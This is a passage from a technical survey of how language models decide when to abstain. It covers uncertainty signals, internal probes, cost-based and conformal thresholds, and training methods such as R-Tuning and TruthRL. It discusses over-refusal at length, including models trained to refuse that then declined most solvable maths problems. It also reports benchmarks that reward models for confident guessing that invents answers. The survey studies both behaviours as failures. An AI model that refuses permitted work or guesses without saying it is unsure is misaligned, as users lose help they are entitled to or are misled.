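Counting exact matches misses answers that agree in different words, such as "Paris" and "It's the French capital". Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, groups the answers by meaning first. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

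*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Ten answers with the same meaning give a semantic entropy of 0. Seven answers of Paris and three of Lyon give 0.61, and ten answers with different meanings give 2.30. The system refuses when the entropy is too high. Another model usually has to judge which answers mean the same thing, which takes more compute and can introduce errors. Like plain agreement, semantic entropy misses a mistake that the model keeps repeating.

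Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, compare questions instead of answers. They argue that a model that should have refused has often answered a different question from the one the user asked. Their method, trace inversion, has three steps:

1. The model answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
2. The model sees only that reasoning, and reconstructs the question that it most likely addressed.
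3. Three checks compare the reconstructed question with the original, and the system refuses if at least two find a mismatch. One check measures the similarity of the two texts numerically, one asks the LLM to compare them, and one uses Granite Guardian, an IBM model that detects unsupported text.

One test question describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book a cab and asks who was not comfortable using the phone, but the text doesn't include the answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reconstructed the question as asking who was *more likely* to be uncomfortable, which encourages a guess based on age. The numerical similarity check did not detect this small change, but Granite Guardian did.

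The experiments measured abstain accuracy across four models and nine datasets. This is the share of questions on which the system either answered correctly or refused when it would have been wrong. Trace inversion averaged 73%, compared with 56% for token probabilities and 54% for stated confidence. It beat the best of five competing methods in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, by 8.7 points on average. On datasets that included unanswerable questions, its accuracy fell 3 to 7 points, while that of the other methods fell about 14 to 20.

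Abstain accuracy is hard to interpret on its own, though, because a system that never refuses gets a score equal to its ordinary accuracy. A score of 73% could therefore be a large improvement or none, depending on how often the model was right to begin with. The method can also miss wrong answers. If a model interprets the question correctly but gives the wrong date, the reconstructed question will still match the original. The method did beat the alternatives on some datasets where every question has an answer, so it seems to detect more than misread questions, but the framework doesn't really explain why.

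### Probing the model's internal states

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input and predicts whether the model should answer. It needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, so only the developers of most commercial models can use one on them. Once trained, it takes little compute to run because it needs only one pass through the model.

In September 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, used internal activity to study why models answer questions that they should refuse. They looked at the moment before a model writes its first token. At that point each possible token has a score, and the study defines a margin:

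Δ = (score of the likeliest token that would begin an answer) − (score of the likeliest token that would begin a refusal)

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched what the model did next in 97.6% of cases.

The study covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The datasets include questions with no known answer, questions about passages that lack the answer, and multi-step questions with one document missing. The margin was usually lower on unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions to refuse, but it was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

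To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each attention head (a part that moves information between positions in the text) and each feed-forward layer (a part that processes each position separately). They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in another. Most gates opened or closed under this pressure. The rest mark the "commit-abstain circuit", a median of 5.2% of the parts. In this circuit, the push towards answering builds up over roughly the first 80% of the model's layers. The push towards refusing mostly comes later and is often too weak to reverse it.

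Amplifying parts of the circuit mostly reduced one kind of mistake while increasing another. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the parts that favour refusing, over-answering fell from 30% to 20% of unanswerable questions, but over-refusal rose from 32% to 42% of answerable ones. Moving a threshold would have a similar effect.

A small neural network that takes the contribution of each part as a separate input and predicts whether the question is answerable gave a better result. It raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% and cut over-refusal from 32% to 13%. A network of the same size given the contributions of randomly chosen parts stayed at 69%, so the choice of parts matters.

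Some of that improvement could come from picking a better cut-off than zero. AUROC removes this effect by measuring the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | AUROC, averaged over ten models |
|---|---|
| Circuit-based network | 0.86 |
| HaMI, a probe that reads the full internal activity | 0.84 |
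| The model's own margin | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 |

The circuit therefore improves the ranking as well as the cut-off, though its lead over an ordinary probe is small. Semantic entropy does badly on this task partly because a model can invent the same answer to an unanswerable question every time, which keeps the entropy low. The study didn't test ordinary factual errors, so the comparison is little evidence of how well semantic entropy finds them.

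On two datasets that it had not seen in training, the network still beat each model's own margin, but the average improvement was 6.9 points instead of 12.2. Removing the parts of the circuit that supposedly favour answering made the models answer more often, not less, and blurred the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these parts also help to tell the two apart.

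### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*

This is more than the 0 points for refusing only when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

When a wrong answer carries no penalty, the threshold is zero and the system should always answer. With *L* = 1, the penalty in AA-Omniscience's net score, the threshold is 50%. With *L* = 3 it is 75%, and with *L* = 9 it is 90%.

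The rule depends on the model's real chance of being right, which may differ from its stated confidence. Suppose *L* = 3 and a model states 80% confidence. That is above the threshold, so answering should gain 0.2 points a question (0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2). If the model is right only 60% of the time when it states 80%, answering loses 0.6 points a question (0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6). The system can fix this by checking how often past answers given with 80% confidence were right, and refusing when it finds the rate is only 60%.

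Refusals often carry a penalty too. If the penalty is *R* points, the threshold falls to (*L* − *R*)/(1 + *L*). For the online shop, *R* might represent the cost of passing a refund question to a human clerk. With *L* = 3 and *R* = 0.5, the assistant should answer when its chance of being right is above 62.5%. These thresholds don't apply to harmful requests, because answering those correctly does harm.

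The rule is older than language models. C. K. Chow worked it out for pattern recognition, where a machine that reads printed characters can either name a character or reject it and leave it to a person. His 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, has the machine reject a character when the probability of its best guess is below 1 − *t*. The value of *t* comes from the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct reading:

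*t* = (cost of a rejection − cost of a correct reading)/(cost of an error − cost of a correct reading)

If the three costs are 0 for a rejection, −1 for a correct reading and *L* for an error, then *t* = 1/(1 + *L*). The machine therefore rejects readings whose probability is below *L*/(1 + *L*), the same threshold as before. If the probabilities are accurate, no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate.

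Many scores, such as semantic entropy, aren't probabilities. A designer can still use them by trying each possible cut-off on questions with known answers and keeping the one that earns the most points. The scores only need to rank answers well by how likely they are to be correct, so they don't have to be calibrated.

### Conformal abstention

A designer may prefer to set a limit on errors, such as wrong answers to at most 5% of questions, instead of putting a price on them. Conformal abstention picks a threshold that meets such a limit, which the formulas below call α:

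1. Collect *n* questions with known answers, let the model answer them all, and record each answer's confidence score and whether it was right.
2. For each possible threshold λ, count the wrong answers that score at or above it. Call this number *W*(λ).
3. Choose the lowest λ for which (*W*(λ) + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 in the numerator allows for a wrong answer to the next question. With 999 labelled questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers, since (49 + 1)/1,000 = 5%. In a 2024 preprint, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues applied conformal methods to LLM refusals, using agreement among repeated answers as the score. A later section covers versions that combine several agents.

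The method guarantees that the chance of a wrong answer to the next question is at most α, averaged over the random choice of the labelled questions and the new one. This holds for any model and any score, though a poor score leads to more refusals.

The guarantee's 5% is a share of all questions, so if the system answers only 20% of them, up to a quarter of its answers could be wrong. The 5% is also an average, so the error rate could be far higher on some topics than on others.

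It depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the labelled questions and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. Random draws from one unchanging pool of questions satisfy it. If the shop sets its threshold on questions about its own stock and then admits outside sellers, the new questions come from a different pool, and the real error rate could be well above 5%. The procedure won't detect this, so the shop has to keep labelling fresh questions and checking the error rate on them.

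### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models don't deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a major reason models keep guessing. In their opening example, they asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

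A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It traces the first errors to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. The paper proves, under simplified assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that a model can still avoid such errors by abstaining.

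Later training could teach models to do that, but developers choose between models largely by accuracy. If a refusal and a wrong answer both score zero, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. Of the ten influential benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even that one may score "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

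Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA. o4-mini answered 21% of the questions correctly and 77% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16% correctly and 21% incorrectly and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. A question might state that a wrong answer loses 3 points, or equivalently that a refusal earns 75% of the credit. Researchers can then run the same test with different penalties to see whether a model adjusts. Under a rubric with instructions to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than the other model, at 22% against 20%.

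They also tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers twice, compares its two answers, and refuses if they disagree. Each cell below gives the average score per SimpleQA question without and then with the safeguard.

| | Accuracy, rule not stated | *L* = 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | *L* = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
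| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| **GPT-5** | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| **Grok 4** | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's ordinary accuracy but improves every model's score when the rule is stated. In the "accuracy, rule stated" column, the gains come from a different procedure, because the rule there forbids refusing and the model instead picks the better of its two answers. The second column shows that a penalty favours the safeguard even when the model isn't told about it. The main reason to state the rule is fairness, since a model can't adjust to a penalty it hasn't been given.

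Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without one is closer to normal use. Their scheme also doesn't account for hedged answers such as "I would guess 2006".

Models may also be unable to follow the stated rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of stated scoring rules in open models, distinguishes refusing more often from refusing at the threshold the rule implies. The results in *Nature* fit this distinction. All four models refused more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 their scores without the safeguard were negative, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question.

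Better incentives alone also can't give a model a better confidence signal. Without one, even a well-calibrated model has to give up many right answers, as in the simulation by Yona and colleagues. Training might at least help models follow the rule. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trained models of several sizes to meet a confidence target set by the user, and concluded that this is feasible.

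## Training a model to refuse, and the side effects

A threshold filters the answers of a finished model. Training can instead make the model itself refuse, but it may also change how much the model gets right and lead it to refuse questions it could have answered.

Most of the methods below use fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples so that its responses become more like them. These examples usually give a right answer to every question, even when the model never learned the fact in question. Training only on such examples teaches the model to guess when it doesn't know the answer instead of saying so.

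### R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, adapted the examples to what the model already knew:

1. Ask the model each question in the training set once.
2. Put the questions it gets right in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set.
3. After the right answer, add "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain one.
4. Fine-tune the model on both sets.

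This version still shows the model the right answer to each question it missed. A variant replaces that answer with a refusal. Zhou and colleagues and other later studies use the variant, with "I don't know" as the target.

The benefits of R-Tuning were uneven. Zhang and colleagues scored how well each model's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones, with 100 as a perfect score. On exam questions in subjects that the training had covered, LLaMA-13B scored 69 after R-Tuning and 52 after ordinary fine-tuning. On short factual questions, the two methods were nearly equal (94.4 against 94.0). On factual questions from new subjects, the smaller LLaMA-7B did worse with R-Tuning (75 against 78).

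R-Tuning had its most striking results on unanswerable questions, such as those about invented concepts. The models refused 87–99% of these, compared with 1–35% after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusal is a general skill that carries over to new tasks. However, these figures don't include answerable questions, so they can't show whether the models had learned when to refuse.

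### Stale labels and over-refusal

R-Tuning's labels describe the model as it was before fine-tuning. Suppose the model gets a question right 40% of the time. It has one attempt, so the question has a 60% chance of going into the uncertain set. If it does, and training then raises the model's success rate to 90%, the old label still pushes the model to refuse.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a stricter test, in which a question counts as unknown only if all of 256 sampled answers are wrong. This avoids most of the errors that come from judging by a single attempt, but the label still can't change as the model learns. When they added these labels to their own training method, its average score fell from 25.6 to 23.2, which they attribute to the labels not keeping up with the model's changing knowledge. That explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is fairly weak,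 because the drop is small and the same labels improved a simpler version of the method.

The evidence for over-refusal is much stronger. Wei and colleagues trained a model on factual questions using the "I don't know" form of R-Tuning, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of solvable school maths problems. The share of problems it solved fell from 83% to 2%, and the share it refused rose from under 1% to 91%. Stale labels can't be the main cause of these refusals, because the training set was not made up of maths problems. The model seems to have learned to refuse questions in general.

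### Separate rewards for refusals and errors

Reinforcement learning trains a model without giving it answers to copy. The model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score counts only accuracy, a refusal gets the same score as a wrong answer. TruthRL instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer.

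The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with the others in its group. The "advantage" of a response with reward *r* is

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With four responses to a question, the TruthRL rewards work out as follows.

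| Responses in the group | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a refusal | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 refusal, 3 wrong | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 right, 1 refusal, 2 wrong | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2 right, 1 refusal, 1 wrong | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

Training makes refusals more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, and less likely when right answers outnumber wrong ones. This 50% threshold follows from the penalty of one point per error. An accuracy-only reward would give all four responses in the top row the same score, so the model would learn nothing from them. Wei and colleagues say that any group containing a right answer discourages refusal, but under their formula the middle row encourages it.

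Because the rewards depend on what the model can do at that point in training, the standard for refusing moves with the model's knowledge.

Wei and colleagues trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1-8B when it answered without documents.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy among attempted |
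|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Reinforcement learning, accuracy only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

R-Tuning and TruthRL make models refuse almost equally often, but TruthRL preserves far more right answers. The answers that Llama still gave after R-Tuning were no more accurate than those of the prompted model. Some of this may be because Llama lost knowledge rather than because it refused the wrong questions, since fine-tuning on right answers alone also made it less accurate. R-Tuning worked better on the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, raising its accuracy among attempted answers from 27% to 46%, though TruthRL raised it to 59%.

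TruthRL also did well on the school maths problems, where the model refused 3% and solved 85%.

The reward for a refusal controls how often the model refuses. In tests on CRAG with documents supplied, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 led to refusal rates of 15%, 24% and 34%, while wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% and then 16%. The three rewards correspond to confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, below which the model does better to refuse. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is best, but their evaluation also gives refusals 0 points, which favours the model trained with that reward. If the evaluation gave half a point per refusal, the model trained with 0.5 would score highest, with 51.6 against 49.2 for the model trained with 0. Developers should therefore choose the reward according to how much harm wrong answers and refusals would do in the intended use.

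### Teaching a model to spot a faulty question

A model may also need to refuse because the question itself is faulty. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a maths problem that defines *x* with an equation, then asks for *x*² + *y* without having mentioned *y*. A useful refusal would point out that *y* is missing, so the paper's reward takes the explanation into account.

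| | Right answer | Refusal | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answerable question** | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Unanswerable question** | – | 0.3, or 1 if it correctly explains the problem | 0 |

The model gets one more point for following the required format. A small checking model compares its explanation with a reference.

On answerable questions, Abstain-R1 scores a refusal below a wrong answer, whereas TruthRL does the reverse. Abstain-R1's reward therefore favours a guess when the model recognises that a problem has a solution but can't find it. This trains the model to detect faulty questions, but does little to make it refuse answerable questions that it can't solve.

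The reward also implies a threshold for refusing. Let *u* be the chance that the question is unanswerable, *p* the chance of a right answer if it is answerable, and *e* the chance that the model would correctly explain what is wrong with an unanswerable question. Refusing earns *u*(0.3 + 0.7*e*) − (1 − *u*) on average, and answering earns (1 − *u*)*p*. If the explanation is certain to be right (*e* = 1), the model should refuse when *u* is above (1 + *p*)/(2 + *p*), which rises from 50% at *p* = 0 to 67% at *p* = 1. If the explanation is certain to be wrong (*e* = 0), the threshold is at least 77%.

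Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 4,600 worked examples that a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, had written for questions from AbstentionBench. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. Their main test has about 2,900 questions.

| | Answerable: right | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused and explained |
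|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49% | 19% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, five examples in the prompt | 50% | 23% | 59% | 44% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57% | 20% | 68% | 55% |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for over-refusal | 46% | 36% | 82% | 64% |
| Abstain-R1, no unanswerable questions in training | 68% | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 9% | 52% | 47% |

Abstain-R1 refused more of the unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1 did, a far larger reasoning model. It also refused answerable questions more than twice as often and answered fewer of them correctly.

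Prompting achieves much of the improvement in refusals. A prompt with five examples, only one of them unanswerable, raised the original model's score from 9% to 59%. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning added another 9 points and made the model more accurate on answerable questions.

The main test also resembles the training data, because both use the same parts of AbstentionBench and the same collection of maths problems. On two benchmarks the model hadn't seen, the share of unanswerable questions it refused rose only from 30% to 40% on one and from 82% to 91% on the other.

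Liang and colleagues report that the method preserves performance on answerable questions, and it does compared with the original model. But the model got 57% of these questions right, while a version trained without unanswerable questions got 68%, so learning to refuse substantially lowered accuracy.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer. Developers usually train them on problems with a checkable solution, so a refusal receives no reward.

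AbstentionBench tests the consequences with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues grouped its 20 datasets into six situations: nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, the model's information may be out of date, the answer is subjective, the context lacks a needed detail, or the user's intent is unclear. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. They made some of the maths and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in existing problems.

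They tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, and mainly report recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined to answer. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of known unknowns to almost zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. More accurate models tended to abstain better on the incomplete maths problems, but worse on questions whose answers had changed since training.

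Kirichenko and colleagues tested how each stage of training affects abstention, using Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage. Fine-tuning on example responses and then on human preferences mostly improved abstention, except when the context lacked a detail. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then made abstention worse.

Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which developers had made them. They were worse at abstaining even on maths and science questions. When s1.1 had more room to reason, its accuracy improved but its abstention stayed flat or fell. The written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. A system prompt that described when to abstain improved abstention in both kinds of model without causing many more needless refusals.

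The benchmark's judge, a small Llama model, agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. Recall also doesn't detect over-refusal, although Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models seldom abstained on answerable questions.

Song, Shi and Zhao study the same problem in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), using maths questions that lack a necessary condition. They found that models trained by reinforcement learning often invent the missing condition and answer with confidence. They call this loss of refusals the hallucination tax. Their question set later became training data for Abstain-R1, which showed a similar effect when trained without unanswerable questions, refusing only 4% of such questions.

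Results for newer models are less alarming. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (June 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues measured abstention before and after reinforcement learning on maths. They scored it on AbstentionBench by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, using a prompt that didn't mention abstaining.

| Model | Change in F1 after ordinary fine-tuning | Change in F1 after pairwise training |
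|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.6 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −14.9 | −4.9 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the three Qwen3 models' abstention scores only slightly, but lowered the small Llama model's score a lot. Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on worked maths solutions improved abstention, raising Qwen3-14B's score from 54 to 62. This is hard to reconcile with AbstentionBench, whose two reasoning models also learned from written solutions but got worse at abstaining. One likely reason is that the Qwen3 models started as raw text predictors that had never learned to converse, while Kirichenko and colleagues started with finished assistants, which had more ability to abstain that training could weaken. However, the Llama model was also a finished assistant, and fine-tuning still improved its score.

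The pairwise training in the last column is meant to protect abstention by teaching a model to judge reasoning. Each example contains a problem, its correct answer and two attempted solutions. The model learns to decide which attempt is more trustworthy, or whether both are good or both bad. To produce the training verdicts, a larger model judged each pair eight times, and Li and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least five judgments agreed.

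After all the training, Qwen3-14B scored 66.4 on abstention with the pairwise method and 60.8 without it, and was also slightly better at maths with it. But the pairwise method used far more examples. When Li and colleagues added about 80,000 maths solutions to the ordinary pipeline instead, the model scored 64.4, so more than half of the improvement could come from the amount of training. Qwen3-4B scored higher with the extra solutions (67.0) than with the pairs (64.5).

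Li and colleagues also fine-tuned directly on refusals, using a mix of unanswerable and answerable problems. This gave a higher F1 than pairwise training, but Qwen3-14B then got only 77% of the answerable questions right, compared with 85%. Over-refusal is therefore still a problem for direct refusal training in 2026.

These results come from models that researchers trained themselves, and companies may train their largest models differently. The low error rate of Gemini 4 Carbon on AA-Omniscience shows that at least one current frontier model declines to answer many factual questions. That benchmark doesn't test questions with missing details or false assumptions, where AbstentionBench found the worst failures.

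### Adjusting the rate after training

Retraining a model every time its operator wants more or fewer refusals would be expensive. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) proposes training the model on responses that each begin with a special token marking them as a refusal or an answer, so the model learns to choose between these tokens before it writes anything else. The operator can then set a threshold, and the model refuses when the probability of the refusal token is above it. If that probability is 0.3, the model refuses at a threshold of 0.2 and answers at a threshold of 0.5. Separate tokens for different kinds of refusal let the operator adjust each kind independently.

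The margin in the commit-abstain study works similarly, but there the researchers had to find the signal in ordinary first words. A dedicated token makes the signal easier to read and control. As with any threshold, reducing wrong answers will usually increase over-refusals. The model also chooses whether to refuse before it answers, so the choice can't take account of doubts that arise while it works on the problem.

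### Asking instead of refusing

Some researchers think refusal is often the wrong goal. Liu and colleagues argue in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) that a model should work out why it is uncertain and deal with the cause. It could search when documents are missing, reason further when a problem is hard, and ask the user when a question is ambiguous. This requires models to identify the cause correctly, but Liu and colleagues found that they tended to attribute their uncertainty to an ambiguous question when the cause was their own limited ability.

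*PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) trains a model to choose between answering, asking for more information and abstaining. Suppose a user asks, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" and the documents say that employees qualify after two years. The model should ask how long the user has worked for their employer, since they can supply that fact. It should abstain only if no reply from the user could provide the missing information.

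Baidya first tried three systems that combine retrieval with checks on the question and the documents, without further training. The best scored 35% on macro F1, which gives the three actions equal weight. He then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 9,000 examples, and it scored 56%. The fine-tuned model abstained in 58% of the cases where it should have, compared with 13% for the untrained system with the best macro F1 and 26% for the simplest one. The comparison with 13% therefore exaggerates the gain.

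The model was worst at asking questions, with an F1 score of 33%, compared with 71% for answering and 63% for abstaining. In conversations with several turns, it chose the right action 26% of the time, which is worse than picking one of the three at random. Baidya blames a short input limit that cut off earlier messages, and calls the result a proof of concept. The sample sizes are also unclear. The test set has 5,218 examples, but the discussion of errors mentions only 30 cases that called for a question.

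Even a model that asked good clarifying questions would sometimes have to refuse. One of Baidya's test questions is about Iceland's GDP, but the system has only geographical facts about the country. Asking the user wouldn't help, because the question is already clear and the user doesn't know the answer. The trained model chose to answer, and the system made up a figure. A search might find the number, but neither searching nor asking the user can establish who wrote a novel that doesn't exist or what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050.

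The same distinction applies to the online shop. If a customer asks for a refund without saying when they bought the headphones, the assistant should ask. But if nobody can find the outside seller's terms, asking the customer for more details only delays the refusal. The assistant should therefore ask first when the user is likely to have the missing information, and otherwise refuse.

Most tests of abstention can't measure this difference. AbstentionBench accepts "I don't know", a caveat or a clarifying question as long as the model doesn't give a definite answer. A model could therefore do well on it and still annoy its users with questions they can't answer.

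### Safety refusals and partial help

Safety training has a similar trade-off with different consequences. A model that refuses more requests will help fewer people do harm, but it will also turn away more people with legitimate reasons to ask. A locksmith and a burglar could send the same request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock. Training can't teach the model to distinguish them by the request alone, so the developer has to decide whether it is worse to help the burglar or refuse the locksmith.

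Because safety refusals and abstentions overlap somewhat inside a model, a developer who reduces safety over-refusal should also check factual questions again.

In August 2025, OpenAI described a different approach in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Earlier training had largely taught its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on how harmful the request looked. Safe-completion training scores the response instead. It penalises responses that break the safety policy, more heavily for more serious violations, and rewards safe responses for being helpful. For the lock request, a model might explain in general terms how locks resist picking and suggest a locksmith, without giving step-by-step instructions. A refusal can also earn credit for helpfulness if it offers a safe alternative.

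OpenAI used this method to train GPT-5 and compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. It reported that GPT-5 was safer on requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and that its remaining unsafe responses were less severe. GPT-5 was also more helpful when its responses stayed within OpenAI's policy on which details are safe to give. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI reported similar benefits in controlled experiments on the training method. OpenAI ran these evaluations itself, and the results depend on that policy.

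Safe completions can reduce over-refusal without full compliance, because the model no longer has to either accept or refuse a whole request. But they are harder to score. A general explanation of locks might count as an answer on one benchmark and a refusal on another, and readers can't tell from either label whether the explanation left out the details a burglar would need.

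## How retrieved documents change what a model admits it does not know

A model with retrieval can draw on its memory and on the retrieved documents. Each may contain or lack the answer, which gives four knowledge states.

| | The documents contain the answer | The documents lack the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the answer** | Answer | Disputed: answer from memory, or refuse |
| **The model doesn't know the answer** | Answer from the documents | Refuse |

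Papers disagree about how to score the top right cell. Zhou and colleagues count a refusal there as over-refusal, as in the monobob example. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, counts any answer as a failure when the supplied text lacks the right answer, even a correct one that the model remembered. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dispute by asking about invented companies and products, which no model can have learned about in training.

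A model has the most reason to answer when the fact doesn't change and the user can check it elsewhere, and the most reason to refuse when the documents are the authority, as with the shop's refund rule.

The table also relies on the documents being accurate. The hardest case is a passage that contains a clear but wrong answer.

### Irrelevant passages and questions the model knows

Zhou and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B on Chinese questions and Llama-3.1-8B on English ones. They chose the language in which each model knew more. The questions were simple factual ones that a single passage can answer. The researchers had each model answer the questions repeatedly without documents, then used its answers to sort the questions into four grades from "highly known" to "unknown". They decided that the model should answer questions in the two better-known grades and refuse the rest.

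The models then received different mixes of helpful and irrelevant passages. The irrelevant passages came from a search for text that resembled the question, so they looked plausible, but they lacked the answer. The most reliable measures of confidence came from sampling 16 answers and checking how far they agreed. The table gives the Brier scores for simple agreement, where lower is better.

| Supplied passages | Llama-3.1-8B, English | Qwen2.5-7B, Chinese |
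|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| 10 irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| 1 helpful, 9 irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| 5 helpful, 5 irrelevant | 0.010 | 0.150 |
| 1 helpful, 19 irrelevant | 0.028 | 0.075 |

A single helpful passage produces most of the improvement in Brier score, and adding ten irrelevant passages barely changes the result. Part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, since a model that is nearly always right scores well by always being confident.

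Zhou and colleagues also conclude that calibration gets worse when every passage is irrelevant, though this finding is less secure. It holds when confidence is measured by agreement, but when they asked the models to state their confidence, the calibration score improved in all eight comparisons (four prompts in two languages). The scores also leave out refused questions, so the first two rows of the table don't cover the same questions.

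Without documents, Qwen refused 3% of all questions and none of those it knew. With ten irrelevant passages, it refused 36% of all questions and 36% of those it knew, so its refusals were almost unrelated to what it knew. The share of known questions it answered wrongly also rose from 22% to 50%. When one of the ten passages was helpful, Qwen refused no questions and answered 86% correctly.

### Training that takes documents into account

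R-Tuning, which teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong, made the over-refusal worse. Zhou and colleagues compared it with in-context fine-tuning, which puts passages into the training examples. They tried four versions:

- **Irrelevant only.** Every example has irrelevant passages. The target is the right answer if the model already knew it, and "I don't know" otherwise.
- **Helpful only.** Every example has helpful passages, and the target is always the right answer.
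- **Both kinds.** Each example has helpful and irrelevant passages, and the target is always the right answer.
- **Combined set.** The training set joins the examples from "irrelevant only" and "both kinds".

The results below are for Qwen. "Good outcomes" are right answers plus proper refusals, as a share of all questions.

| Training | Known questions refused, 10 irrelevant passages | Known questions answered wrongly, 10 irrelevant passages | Good outcomes, 10 irrelevant passages | Good outcomes, 1 helpful and 9 irrelevant |
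|---|---|---|---|---|
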